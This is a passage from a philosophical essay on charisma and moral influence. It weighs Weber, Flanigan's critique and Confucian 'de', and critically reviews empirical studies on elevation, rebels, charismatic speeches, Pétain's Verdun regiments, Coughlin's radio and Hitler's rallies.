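The encyclopedia entry *Charisma, Routinization of* quotes Weber's view that charismatic authority "cannot remain stable" and must turn into tradition, rules, or a mixture of the two. *Toward a Theory of the Routinization of Charisma* (1972) adds that it may simply dissolve. Followers may look for the leader's gift in his children, or attach it to an office and whoever holds it. Suppose Carl's speaker founds a society, and thirty years later it has a constitution, an annual fee and a rule about leather. Its younger members never heard about the calf and keep the rule because the society does, so their values are even less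 connected to reasons than Carl's. But any of them can propose an amendment, which nobody could have done in the hall.

### What the speaker does

Antonakis and colleagues define charisma as values-based, symbolic and emotional signalling. They object that many older definitions are circular. If charismatic leaders are defined as those who have profound effects on their followers, then the claim that charisma has profound effects is true by definition. They took the idea of a signal from economics, where it means something visible that a person does partly to communicate. Followers can't observe a leader's competence or intentions directly, so they rely on the leader's signals to judge them.

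If a leader appeals to values his audience shares, listeners infer that he is also brave, wise and competent, and they give him the benefit of the doubt when his record is unclear. Listeners who reject his values may loathe him. Cattle farmers, for example, might have walked out on Carl's speaker. Wilms, Bastardoz and colleagues point out in *Are we on the same page?* that the assumption that charisma depends on shared values is central to the theory, but that nobody had tested it causally. If it is true, charisma is better at moving people further in a direction they already favour than at giving them entirely new values.

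The techniques are ordinary. *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, by Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti, lists nine verbal techniques: metaphors, stories and anecdotes, expressions of moral conviction, statements of what the group feels, high expectations, confidence that the group can meet them, contrasts, lists and rhetorical questions. It also lists three nonverbal techniques, which are gestures, facial expressions and an animated voice. The story of the calf is an anecdote, and the remark about the generation that would end this combines high expectations with confidence.

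They also tested whether people can learn these techniques. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned 34 middle managers to training or a control group and collected co-workers' ratings before the workshop and three months after it. In a second study, independent raters judged a speech that 41 MBA students gave before the training and again six weeks later. Training raised ratings of charisma by about 0.6 of a standard deviation on average, and raters also saw the more charismatic people as more like leaders. The second study had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from practice, although the researchers tried to correct for this. The training was not meant to improve moral judgement, so a person can become noticeably more persuasive on moral questions in a few weeks without becoming any wiser about them.

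Speaking techniques do not explain every case of charisma. Hipólito Yrigoyen, who became president of Argentina in 1916, had given one short public talk in his life. According to *Charisma and Representation*, he received followers one at a time in a small dark office and spoke so softly and obscurely that they left convinced he was a saint.

### Moving an audience in three steps

If Antonakis and colleagues are right that listeners respond to values they share, it is less clear how a speaker could change those values. Fiol, Harris and House (1999), in *Charismatic leadership*, proposed that speakers do this in three phases, an idea they adapted from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. Seyranian and Bligh (2008), in *Presidential charismatic leadership*, explain the theory and test it again.

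In the first phase, frame-breaking, the leader loosens people's attachment to the way things are, either by weakening their wish to keep it or by reducing their fear of change. Carl's speaker might say that the Sunday roast is not as innocent as it looks, or that nobody ever died from going without bacon. If this works, listeners become neutral. In frame-moving, the leader turns that neutrality into a wish to abandon the old way or a fear of continuing it, perhaps by asking the audience what they will tell their grandchildren. In frame-realigning, he turns that wish or fear into a desire for his own alternative and calls for action, such as signing a pledge that evening.

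As reasoning, this sequence is weakest at the step from the second phase to the third. Someone sickened by what happened to the calf has some reason to want change. She could want stricter slaughterhouses, less meat or no meat at all, and the story gives her no reason to prefer one of these to the others. Anyone arguing for one of them would have to defend the choice, but a speaker who has brought the hall to its feet can go from condemning what happened to asking for a particular pledge without anyone noticing that he hasn't defended it.

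The evidence for the theory itself is modest. Fiol and colleagues coded 42 speeches by twentieth-century American presidents, one each from the beginning, middle and end of every first term. Charismatic presidents used more negation (words such as "not"), more inclusive language and more abstract language, particularly in the middle of the term. Seyranian and Bligh used a computer to count words in 112 speeches by 17 presidents. Ten political scientists had rated the presidents' charisma, and the two Roosevelts, Kennedy, Reagan and Clinton were classed as charismatic. These five again used more negation than the others in the middle years, but the others used more in their first year, when frame-breaking should have been under way. The charismatic presidents used more inclusive words and vivid imagery throughout, with no peak in the middle.

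Both studies also equate each phase with a period of the presidency, a crude measure of how far an audience has changed its mind. Both count the speaker's words without measuring whether any listener's values changed. The three phases plausibly describe how a speech like the one Carl heard might work, but neither study shows that it works that way.

Seyranian and Bligh suggest a different mechanism that fits their results somewhat better. The leader first presents himself as one of the group, then gradually changes how the group sees itself until the new value is part of its identity. If this is what happened to Carl, he came to oppose eating meat mainly by identifying with a generation that thinks it is wrong, rather than by reaching that conclusion himself. To return to his old view, he would have to give up a flattering picture of himself as well as a belief.

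### Flanigan's argument

Weber treated charisma as morally neutral, and many would agree, since both good and bad leaders have it. In *Charisma and Moral Reasoning*, the philosopher Jessica Flanigan (2013) thinks this neutrality is what is wrong with it. Traits such as a confident manner and a well-controlled voice make people more likely to follow someone but have nothing to do with knowing what is right. A follower who responds to them therefore skips moral deliberation, including about whom to follow, and defers without making any of the checks that could justify deference. He deserves less praise than someone who thought the matter through if the leader is right, and more blame if the leader is wrong.

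Flanigan supports the first part of this argument mostly with studies from management and psychology. In one, researchers gave groups mathematical problems and found that the people who became leaders were confident and dominant but no better at mathematics than the rest of their group. In another, corporate professionals who scored high on a checklist for psychopathy were also rated highly for charisma. Some patients were less satisfied with doctors who consulted reference books before prescribing.

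These findings support the claim that people often give authority to the wrong person. They are much weaker evidence that charisma stops people thinking, since people can choose a confident group leader without believing his answers. Psychopaths tend to be charismatic, but this does not imply that charismatic people tend to be psychopaths, because psychopaths are much rarer than charming people. In charisma's favour, Flanigan also reports that patients are more likely to follow the advice of charismatic doctors and to receive effective care from them.

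Flanigan's crucial claim is that charismatic leaders change followers' moral identities and suspend their judgement. She relies partly on research into "transformational" leadership, a broader style that includes developing and encouraging followers. Antonakis and colleagues later criticised much of this literature. Researchers often treated the two kinds of leadership as one and measured them with questionnaires that followers filled in. A follower who already shares his manager's values, or whose team has had a good year, may rate the manager as inspiring for that reason, so a correlation between the ratings and the follower's values does not show which caused which. Flanigan grants that charisma would be much less of a problem if better research found no effect on deliberation. Her argument is best read as conditional, applying to followers who do stop thinking.

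Her example of such a follower who ends up on the right side is a racist who hears Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, concludes that King must be right because he is so commanding, and gives up his racism. She is glad that he does, but asks whether he would have kept it if King had argued with equal skill for a return to slavery, or if a dull speaker had made King's actual arguments.

Flanigan treats these questions together, but only the one about slavery exposes a fault. If the man would have agreed with King whatever he argued for, he has learned nothing about race. Needing a good speaker is different, because some people who would never have sat through a dull lecture on civil rights understood what King said once they were listening, and would have been appalled by a speech in favour of slavery. Charisma was necessary for their change of mind, but it was not their reason for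 it. Flanigan reasons the same way about the apostle Paul. She thinks his conversion would have been better had it come from deliberation, because without divine intervention he would have gone on persecuting Christians. By that standard, Arjun's change of mind is flawed too, since without that lunch he would still be eating meat.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps the slave Jim escape because he sympathises with him, although he believes that doing so is wrong. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral credit, because his sympathy shows that he has come to see Jim as a person whom slavery wrongs. Flanigan allows that this may be true of sympathy but denies it of charisma, since being drawn to a speaker is not a response to anything that matters morally. That seems right about a listener who is moved by the speaker, but a good speaker may move people by getting them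 to see something else. Flanigan's criticism applies in full if the speaker's voice shook Carl. But if the calf's fear shook him, he was responding to what makes meat production questionable, and the speaker's gift lay in making him look at it.

Flanigan illustrates how charisma can increase a follower's blame with two followers of Jim Jones, the preacher whose settlement at Jonestown in Guyana ended in the deaths of more than 900 people in 1978. She imagines that both take part in murdering a visiting congressman because Jones told them to. Ben is moved by Jones's speeches and never considers whether the killing is wrong. Anne reasons that the visit is an act of aggression by a persecuting government, that her community is at war, and that she is a just combatant. Both do something terrible, but Flanigan thinks Ben is worse because he was also negligent. She compares him to a surgeon who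 operates on the wrong side of a brain because he didn't check which side needed surgery.

I am not sure that Ben is worse. Anne has considered the question and endorsed murder, and she could reach that conclusion again on her own, whereas Ben might come to his senses after a month away from Jones. Jones influenced Anne too. She presumably learned from him that the government was persecuting them, so she may have done her own reasoning from premises she accepted because of his charisma.

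The account of Ben also contains a tension. If Jones's speeches really mesmerised him, he was less able to deliberate, and we usually blame people less for what they do in that condition. If he could have stopped to think and didn't, he was negligent, but then charisma did not take away his capacity for moral reasoning. Flanigan answers that ignorance excuses only when it is itself excusable. That principle is reasonable, and it makes Ben's earlier choices relevant. He may have been helpless on the day of the murder and still be to blame for staying after he first saw things that should have worried him.

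Flanigan thinks the worst cases are those in which followers knowingly do wrong because a charismatic leader wants them to. A survivor of Jonestown said he knew the degrading rituals there were wrong but did nothing to stop them. His moral reasoning reached the right answer, so charisma had not replaced it, but he lacked the will to act on that answer.

### What an audience's agreement shows

A charismatic speaker can make an audience's agreement weaker evidence that his view is sound, even if nobody in the audience is mesmerised. In an invented example, a charismatic speaker wins over 90% of listeners when his view is sound and 80% when it is unsound, while a plain speaker wins over 50% and 20%.

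| | Charismatic speaker | Plain speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners won for a sound view | 90% | 50% |
| Listeners won for an unsound view | 80% | 20% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.125 | 2.5 |
| Chance that the view is sound if a listener agrees, starting from even odds | 53% | 71% |

Listeners are two and a half times as likely to agree with the plain speaker when the view is sound as when it is unsound, so their agreement is decent evidence that it is sound. Agreement with the charismatic speaker is almost no evidence, and that includes a listener's own agreement. If Carl notices on the way home how convinced he feels, he should remember that he would probably feel much the same if the speaker had been wrong.

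Audiences are sometimes better off with a charismatic speaker than a plain one. Suppose a charismatic speaker persuades 90% of listeners when his view is sound and 80% when it is not, while a plain speaker persuades 50% and 20%, and that listeners who are not persuaded reject the view. If half of each speaker's views are sound, the charismatic speaker leaves 55% of listeners with the right opinion on average, and the plain speaker leaves 65%. If 90% of the views are sound, the figures are 83% and 53%. The two do equally well when 60% are sound. Charisma is therefore useful to an audience when the speaker is usually right, but the audience's enthusiasm doesn't show whether he is, so they need another way to recognise a good judge.

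Counting raised hands can show whether a charismatic speaker's view is sound only if the organisers know in advance exactly how persuasive he is. Suppose that in a hall of a thousand people who make up their minds independently, 900 would raise their hands for a sound view and 800 for an unsound one. If the organisers underestimate his persuasiveness by ten percentage points, they will take an unsound view for a sound one. The same mistake about the plain speaker would do no harm, because the gap between 500 hands for a sound view and 200 for an unsound one is much larger.

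All this depends on the assumption that charisma raises agreement with unsound views more than with sound ones. If a vivid speaker instead helped people follow an argument and notice its faults, he might persuade 90% of listeners of a sound view and 20% of an unsound one. Listeners would then be 4.5 times as likely to agree with him when his view was sound, so their agreement would be better evidence than agreement with the plain speaker.

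### Charisma in the service of reasons

Some of the techniques that Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti list could have that effect. A contrast shows what a question is about, and people remember stories longer than statistics. Even a good argument has no effect on people who have stopped listening. Flanigan wonders whether rejecting charisma might leave leaders and followers with only moral reasoning to guide them. That might happen if everybody gave it up, but if only scrupulous people did, less scrupulous people would still use it to win followers.

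Charisma can also help people who have already decided what is right. The survivor who knew that the rituals were wrong did not need another argument, but he might have needed somebody to stand up in front of the community and make resistance seem possible. Such a leader gives people the nerve to do what they already believe is right, without changing their moral reasoning. Flanigan accepts that charisma may be valuable in ways her argument does not cover, for instance by winning consent where a worse leader would use force, or by building solidarity in a good cause.

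The early Confucians went further and treated the power to attract followers as a natural effect of goodness. They called it *de*, which translators render as "virtue", "power" or "moral charisma". According to *Intellectual Charisma* (Stephens, 2023), the word meant both being virtuous and the influence that virtue brings. In the *Analects*, Confucius advises a ruler to influence people to be good instead of punishing them, because the ruler's *de* will move them as the wind moves the grass.

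On this view, a person's attractiveness would be evidence of goodness, whereas Weber assumed that the two need not go together. As a claim about everyone who attracts followers, it is false, since Jones attracted many. A Confucian can reply that Jones had some other power and not *de*. That may be so, but the two could feel the same to a follower. Flanigan would also object that grass bending in the wind does not deliberate. The Confucian view is more convincing about people like Edith's nurse, who influences others through years of daily behaviour, because that is harder to fake than a speech. Confucius was also comparing *de* with punishment, which does not help people understand why anything is wrong.

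Stephens develops an intellectual counterpart that avoids the problem of the grass. On his account, a person acts with intellectual charisma when she influences someone else to act in a more intellectually virtuous way, for example with more curiosity, care or appropriate scepticism. A lecturer's enthusiasm may make students curious. Chris Voss, a former FBI hostage negotiator, describes using a slow, calm voice to get the other side to think more clearly. Flanigan distrusts influence by manner and mood, but in these cases it makes people deliberate better.

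The evidence is suggestive at best. Experiments have linked a good mood to more creative problem-solving, but the effects are small on average, and psychologists have failed to replicate many similar findings. Mood also affects people differently. In some studies, people prone to anxiety did better when researchers made them worried than when they made them happy. Stephens concludes that intellectual charisma is plausibly real but that we can't yet say with confidence how to exercise it. He also defines it by its effects, so it improves people's thinking by definition, and the open question is who has it. To find out whether Carl's speaker does, one could check whether people left the hall with better questions about meat or no questions at all.

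The philosopher Terry Price argues in *Leadership and the Ethics of Influence* that influence can be morally troubling even when nobody is forced. Defenders of charisma often say that the audience acts by choice, as Carl did when he went, stayed and stood up. But Price thinks influence is troubling largely because, unlike physical force, it works "through agency, not around it". To influence people, a leader often has to work out what motivates them and use it to handle them, which risks treating them as instruments. On this view, it matters morally who is ultimately in control, as well as whether anyone has bypassed a person's agency.

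This objection applies even where Flanigan's does not. Even if Carl did reason during the speech and was moved by the calf, the speaker still chose the calf, the order of the story and the moment to ask for the pledge because he knew how people like Carl react. He used Carl's decency to get what he wanted. Price thinks leaders can be justified in influencing followers, so the objection doesn't necessarily show that Carl's speaker acted wrongly. Much would depend on whether he would have been willing to explain his methods to the audience afterwards, and whether they would still have agreed with him.

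## What experiments and history show about admired and charismatic people

Edith's admiration for the nurse and Carl's evening in the hall are plausible examples, but they don't show how often such things happen. Researchers mostly measure what is easy to record, such as how people feel after a film, how long they help with a dull task, or how their town votes. Any of these can change while people's values stay the same. Someone may give more to charity because a film has put her in a warm mood, and a voter may abandon a president because a priest has told him that the president takes bribes. Even a lifelong change of values may not bring any moral understanding in Hills's sense.

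### Being moved by another person's goodness

Elevation is the warm feeling people have when they witness goodness. *Moral Elevation and Economic Games*, a paper from 2019, lists its signs as warmth in the chest, tears, sometimes a lump in the throat, hopeful thoughts about humanity and a wish to become a better person. People can feel it without gaining anything themselves, for instance when they watch somebody help a stranger.

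Schnall, Roper and Fessler (2010), in *Elevation Leads to Altruistic Behavior*, showed some participants an uplifting film clip and others a neutral one. Those who saw the uplifting clip were more likely to volunteer afterwards for another, unpaid study. In a second experiment, a third group watched a comedy clip, to test whether a good mood alone would have the same effect. Participants who saw the uplifting clip spent about twice as long helping the experimenter with a tedious task as those in either of the other groups.

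*How Can Prosocial Behavior Be Motivated?*, from 2018, mentions similar results for donations to charity. *Effects of Moral Elevation on Children's Implicit and Explicit Prosociality*, from 2025, cites research in which the rate of volunteering was 37% higher three months after researchers had induced elevation. If that result is solid, elevation can affect behavior for months.

An experiment with 227 people gives some reason to doubt that watching exceptional kindness makes people kinder. Over eleven days, some participants repeatedly watched videos of exceptional kindness while the rest watched nature films. The kindness videos had no direct effect on participants' willingness to help others, knowledge sharing at work, or general wellbeing. The only effect was indirect, through the viewers who felt elevated. But people who are easily moved may also be kinder to begin with, so this is weak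 evidence that the feeling made anyone kinder.

*Moral elevation and prosocial behavior in college students* (2026) examines whether elevation leads people to help others by making them grateful, and whether this depends on how empathetic they are.

All of these results could occur without anyone acquiring a new value. Schnall's participants presumably believed in helping people before they arrived, and the tedious task had nothing to do with the film. Elevation seems to make people more willing, at least for a while, to do what they already consider good. That could explain why Edith started filling the neighbour's water bowl, since she already believed dogs shouldn't go thirsty, but it doesn't explain well how she came to think eating meat is wrong.

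### Exemplars within reach

Zagzebski's advice to start with people only somewhat better than oneself has some experimental support. Han, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*, had undergraduates read stories in a laboratory. Those who read about people whose goodness seemed attainable later did more voluntary service than those who read about people whose goodness seemed out of reach, or who read stories with no moral content. In middle-school classes, stories about pupils' peers promoted volunteering more than stories about historical figures.

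The classroom result is less secure than the laboratory one because the researchers worked with whole classes and did not assign each pupil at random. A more enthusiastic teacher or a closer group of friends could account for part of the difference.

Han and colleagues measured volunteering, which is behaviour and may not reflect a change in values. A story about a classmate who spends Saturday mornings at a food bank might give a pupil a new concern for hungry people, or it might only inform him that people his age can do this and that it takes a morning. The second effect would explain equally well why a story about a classmate prompts more volunteering than one about a historical hero, which describes nothing the pupil could soon do himself.

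The experiments also can't show which kind of exemplar would teach people better values. An exemplar is attainable partly because she shares her admirers' outlook, so she may share its faults, as the admired slave owners of classical Athens did.

### Resenting people who act on principle

People who do the right thing can also irritate those who don't. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) got participants to do something slightly wrong, such as making a speech against their own convictions or taking part in a task with a racist slant. The participants then learned about a rebel who had refused on principle. Those who had gone along disliked the rebel, but people who had only observed did not. In the speech experiment, observers preferred the rebel to someone who had complied.

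Participants seem to have disliked the rebel because they expected the rebel to look down on them. This expectation statistically accounted for their reaction. The dislike disappeared when the researchers first asked participants to describe a trait or value that was important to them, presumably because this made them feel secure enough to bear the comparison.

Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, found something similar when they asked meat eaters about vegetarians. In the first study, 47% of participants came up with negative words for vegetarians, and those who more strongly expected vegetarians to feel morally superior used more negative words. In a second study, participants rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first imagined what vegetarians thought of meat eaters.

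These experiments measured feelings about a person, and people who dislike someone may still be troubled by what that person says. But the results help explain why the nurse, who never lectured anyone, had more influence than a reproachful vegetarian might have. They also complicate the advice to choose exemplars within reach. The rebel annoyed only the participants who had faced the same choice and done worse, and they were the people for whom he was most relevant as a model. A classmate who volunteers may inspire pupils who have never thought about volunteering but annoy those who have just refused.

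### What charismatic speeches do to listeners

The training studies described earlier showed that people can learn to sound more charismatic, but not that this changes what their listeners do. In *Just Words? Just Speeches?*, Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does. They hired temporary workers to prepare letters for a fundraising campaign. Before starting, some heard an ordinary speech and others heard one full of charismatic techniques. The charismatic speech raised output by about 17%, roughly as much as strong financial incentives did.

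In laboratory experiments, the same researchers had participants listen to speeches and then play a public goods game. Each player can keep her money or put it into a common pot, which the researchers enlarge and divide equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping her money. Speeches with more charismatic elements raised contributions by up to 19%. The size of the effect varied and seemed to depend on the social setting where people heard the speech.

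This is the best evidence that charisma itself has an effect, because the researchers decided who heard which speech and recorded what people did. It is much weaker evidence that charisma changes values. The workers may have come to care more about the cause, or they may have wanted to please a likeable speaker. Paying people more for each letter raised output by about the same amount, and nobody supposes that this changes what they think is right.

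Flanigan's claim that charisma suspends judgement needs evidence about what goes on in followers' minds. *The Power of Charisma* (Schjoedt, Stødkilde-Jørgensen and colleagues, 2011) comes closest to providing it. This brain-imaging study had a few dozen participants, some of them Christians who believed that certain people have healing powers and the others secular. In the scanner, they listened to prayers by three speakers, whom the researchers described as a non-Christian, an ordinary Christian and a Christian known for healing.

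When the Christians listened to the supposed healer, activity fell in a network of frontal and temporal regions that help people plan and keep track of what they are doing, among other things. Believers whose activity fell further later rated the speaker as more charismatic and reported a stronger sense of God's presence. These responses apparently depended on what the researchers had told them about the speaker, which fits Weber's view that charisma depends on how followers regard a leader.

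The data fall well short of showing that the believers' judgement switched off, though Flanigan's supporters might read them that way. The regions do many jobs, and their activity might also fall in someone who is relaxed, absorbed or expecting nothing surprising. The group was small, the believers had accepted the healer's powers before the scan, and a prayer makes few claims that a listener could examine. The researchers measured brain activity and feelings, but did not test whether the believers would accept a bad argument more readily from the healer than from anyone else.

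Persuasive skill can work without personal standing. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These systems had no life story, such as years of kindness or a war record, for listeners to admire.

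### The towns that served under Pétain

Philippe Pétain gained power in France in 1940 through his standing, with hardly any need for eloquence. The French credited him with saving the country as a general at the Battle of Verdun in 1916. After Germany defeated France, parliament voted full powers to Pétain, who was 84. He set up the authoritarian Vichy regime, which collaborated with the Nazis until the Allies liberated France in 1944.

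Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2020), in *Heroes and Villains*, tried to measure how far Pétain's reputation spread his politics. The French army rotated its regiments through Verdun so that exhausted troops could rest. Of the 153 line regiments that fought there, 92 arrived while Pétain was in direct command, between late February and 1 May 1916, and the others served under his successors. The timing had nothing to do with the politics of the towns that had raised the regiments, and the two groups of towns had voted alike in 1914. Later differences between them might therefore come from their men having served under Pétain.

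The economists then coded a list of 95,314 active Nazi collaborators that French military intelligence had compiled at the end of the war. Towns whose regiments had served under Pétain at Verdun had about 7% more collaborators per head than similar towns nearby. The economists found no such excess in towns whose men had served under him at other points in his career, had fought at Verdun after his promotion, or had fought in other famous battles such as the Marne and the Somme. In the final version, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2023) reported that the effect extended beyond the veterans.

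The left's share of the vote in the same towns was already 11% lower than elsewhere in 1919, and the right's share was 7.7% higher in the first round of the 1936 election. The second round was a week later, and two days before it Pétain gave a front-page interview against the left-wing Popular Front. Between the two rounds, the towns swung about seven percentage points from left to right.

Cagé and colleagues explain this by the credibility and status that heroism brings. A man who has risked his life for his country has shown that he puts it before himself, so people believe him when he says that an unpopular policy is for the country's good. The veterans of Verdun also shared Pétain's credential and took pride in saying "I did Verdun," which would mean less if he was a traitor. That gave them a motive to stand by him whether or not he was right, and the more they had committed to him, the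 harder it would be to give up their loyalty.

Historians objected to the comparison's use of both local regiments and the list of collaborators. The statistician Andrew Gelman set out the dispute in a blog post, *Heroes and villains* (2024). By the time of Verdun, the army had mixed its regiments. Of the infantrymen in one year's intake who had enlisted at the Châteauroux recruitment office and died by the end of 1916, only 10% were still in the local regiment. The historians also pointed out that little is known about the origin of the list of collaborators. It has 9,403 names for the fascist French Popular Party, which historians estimate had 40,000 to 50,000 members.

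The economists replied that mixing the regiments would blur the difference between the two groups of towns, so the true effect must be larger than their estimate. Gelman accepts that this is right on average if the mixing was unrelated to later politics. But blurring also weakens the signal relative to the noise, so some other difference between the towns could more easily produce the result. An average town had only 2.4 names on the list, so the 7% could also reflect how thoroughly the compilers covered different places.

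The sociologist David Weakliem reanalysed the collaboration data on his blog, Just the Social Facts (2024). Collaborators recruit their neighbours, so they cluster in some towns much more than they would if each had decided independently. He therefore used a negative binomial model, which allows for this clustering, and it fitted much better than the Poisson model the economists had used as a check.

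| Statistical model | Extra collaborators in the Pétain towns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares (the economists' main result) | about 7% | 3% to 11% |
| Poisson (the economists' check) | about 21% | −2% to 50% |
| Negative binomial (Weakliem) | about 9% | −1.5% to just over 20% |

Weakliem concludes that the evidence for extra collaborators is weak at best, and notes that a stricter calculation would widen his interval further. His objection does not apply to the voting results, though Gelman would want to know what else differed between the two groups of towns over those twenty years. It is reasonable to think that the Pétain towns drifted to the right, but much less clear that they produced more collaborators.

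Cagé and colleagues inferred a change in values from behaviour, namely votes and collaboration. The shift built up over years and outlasted Pétain's conviction for treason, which fits that inference. The 1936 swing fits it badly, because people rarely revise their political values in two days but can easily take a hero's word about which side is dangerous.

### A priest on the radio and a candidate in an aeroplane

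Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in the United States, had 30 million radio listeners a week in the 1930s. He mixed populism with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism, and by 1936 he was campaigning against President Franklin Roosevelt. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Wang (2021) estimated Coughlin's effect on that year's election.

Places where many people listened to Coughlin probably already differed from other places, so Wang used differences in radio reception caused by hills. Hills weaken a signal regardless of local politics, so similar counties could receive the programme well or badly by chance. According to *Tianyi Wang*, a short Sciencenews.dk profile, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered Roosevelt's share of the vote by about two percentage points. The effect was larger among Catholics and lasted after Coughlin had left the air. Places more exposed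 to him were also more likely to form a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund, and they bought fewer war bonds in the Second World War.

Wang also calculated a persuasion rate, which is roughly the share of listeners the programme won over among those not already on the speaker's side. He told the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that Coughlin's rate was about 28%. An earlier study found a rate of about 11% for Fox News, and most estimates for news media lie between 6% and 20%. The estimated rate for Salem, a religious-conservative radio broadcaster in the United States, is only about 3%, although the change in voting lasted through at least five presidential elections.

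Adolf Hitler's speeches seem likely to have had a still larger effect, which is why Selb and Munzert (2018) studied them in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*. Between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and the election of March 1933, Hitler made 455 public appearances before at least 4.5 million people. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932.

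Hitler chose where to speak, so comparing the places he visited with all the others would be misleading. Selb and Munzert worked out what predicted a visit, such as the number of voters, the closeness of the last result and the distance to an airfield. They then matched each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about as likely to get a visit, and compared how the vote changed from one election to the next. They excluded the visited county's immediate neighbours as matches in case the effect had spilled over. Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero, as a share of eligible voters. The largest was a 2.4-point fall in turnout in 1930, possibly because Nazi violence around the rallies kept opponents at home.

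The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg's government had cut the campaign to six days, and Hindenburg didn't campaign. Hitler hired an aeroplane and spoke 21 times, sometimes in five places in one day. His appearances gained him votes, though far too few to win.

Hitler's personal appeal may still have mattered. The study measured only what a visit added locally, on top of posters, newspapers and party members' work, so it would miss any effect that reached the whole country equally. Selb and Munzert also couldn't tell who had attended. If most of the crowd already supported him, the speeches had few people to convert. They found no hidden effect when they checked different distances, crowd sizes and numbers of visits, but they allow that the speeches may have helped to raise money or recruit members.

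Coughlin's results and Hitler's are hard to compare directly, since Wang measured months of exposure and Selb and Munzert measured visits that mostly happened once. But the difference suggests that repetition and a lack of opposing voices may matter more than skill as a speaker. Coughlin spoke to people on the radio every week, and he had the most effect on Catholics, who had reason to think that a priest shared their values. Hitler had the most effect in the one campaign in which hardly anyone was answering him. Selb and Munzert also cite research by Maja Adena and colleagues, who found that places with better radio reception gave the Nazis less support before 1933, when broadcasts were mostly hostile to them, and more support soon after the party took control of the stations.

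### After the founder has gone

Weber expected a charismatic leader's authority to last only if it turned into rules or tradition. In parts of Latin America, it has lasted without changing much into either. Juan Perón became president of Argentina in 1946, and no non-Peronist president completed a full term after that until Mauricio Macri did in 2019. Years after Hugo Chávez died in 2013, with Venezuela's economy in ruins, about a third of Venezuelans still expressed a deep personal attachment to his movement. In Peru, Keiko Fujimori won 40% of the first-round vote in 2016, largely because she was the daughter of former president Alberto Fujimori.

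Loyalty in these movements doesn't pass automatically to whoever holds the office. Chávez named Nicolás Maduro as his successor, but many of Chávez's followers deny that Maduro is his true heir and hope for a better one. In Argentina, Carlos Menem and later Néstor and Cristina Kirchner took up Perón's role on their own initiative, years after his death, and did much better than handpicked successors do. Successors also do better when they appear during a crisis, when followers are looking for somebody to rescue them.

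Chávez had won his followers partly by recognising poor people whom other politicians ignored, and partly by quick and visible reforms. Within a year of his taking office, 72% of voters approved his new constitution. By 2005 his government had set up some 6,000 urban land committees to help poor citizens gain property rights. Within a few years many of these programmes were failing or depended on his favour, but his followers still regarded him as their saviour. He also presented himself as the heir of Simón Bolívar, who had freed Venezuela from Spain, so abandoning Chávez could feel like abandoning the country.

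In a 2007 survey by the Latin American Public Opinion Project, people's attachment to Chávez's movement was much more closely connected with their feelings about Chávez himself than with the movement's programmes or organisations. Like the leadership questionnaires that Antonakis and colleagues criticised, the survey can't show which caused which. The examples show that loyalty can outlive a founder by decades without becoming attached to any settled set of policies. They can't show how often loyalty outlives a founder, because they are all movements that survived.

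### Good and bad outcomes

The bad outcomes in these studies came from ordinary kinds of influence. The techniques that made temporary workers prepare more letters for a fundraising campaign would presumably have worked for a worse cause. Pétain's neighbours trusted him because he had proved his courage, which is also a sensible reason to trust a firefighter. Cagé and colleagues point out that heroes usually recommend things people already approve of, so it is hard to tell the hero's influence from the appeal of what he recommends. They chose Vichy because its policies ran against the values that the same soldiers had fought for. Heroes' influence is therefore easiest to detect in cases that went wrong, which makes such cases a poor basis for estimating how often admiration does harm.

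Some differences between the cases seem to matter, though none of the researchers tested them by comparing good outcomes with bad ones. One is whether the reason for admiring someone is relevant to the question. Pétain's record showed that he would make sacrifices for France, but it was no evidence that dictatorship was a good idea. The nurse's kindness to people is more relevant to how one should treat animals.

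Followers also do better when they keep hearing other views. The German results suggest that a skilled speaker has limited power over people who can also hear his opponents. Those people can at least compare his case with his opponents' case.

Some followers also had much more to lose by leaving than others. If Edith decides that the nurse was wrong about meat, she loses very little and can keep admiring the nurse. A veteran of Verdun who turned against Pétain gave up part of what made people at home respect him. When followers would lose a lot by changing their minds, their continued loyalty is poor evidence that they still find the leader's views convincing, and leaders who want to keep them have an incentive to make leaving harder.

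### Whether anyone came to understand the reasons

None of these studies shows that followers came to understand why the values they had adopted were right, because the researchers didn't ask. They recorded warm feelings, hours of help, contributions, votes and names on a list. Someone could score highly on all of these while knowing no more about the reasons than Carl did the morning after the meeting.

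The few hints in the historical evidence mostly point the other way. Peronist presidents have governed from the left and from the right and reversed one another's policies, while much of the movement's following stayed. People who had accepted the earlier policies because they understood the reasons for them should have left at one of these turns. A Peronist might answer that the constant value was concern for working people and that only the means changed. That is possible, but then the followers were relying on their leaders to say which policies served that value. Coughlin had supported Roosevelt in 1932. If the listeners who turned against Roosevelt in 1936 were the same people Coughlin had won over for him earlier, they were following the priest rather than an argument. Wang's county figures can't show whether they were the same people.

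Researchers could test whether charisma helps people understand a moral view. Some people would hear a charismatic speech for the view, others a plain speech with the same arguments, and others no speech. A month later, everyone would explain the view in their own words and judge a case that neither speech had mentioned, like the plate of mussels for Arjun and Tess. Researchers could then tell half the listeners that the speaker had since changed his mind. Listeners who had understood the reasons would mostly keep their view, while those who had only followed the speaker would tend to drop it. If a vivid speech helps people follow an argument, the charismatic group would do better than the plain group on the new case. If it replaces the argument, as Flanigan fears, the charismatic group would agree with the view more strongly than the plain group but explain it less well.

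## How one person's influence spreads through a group

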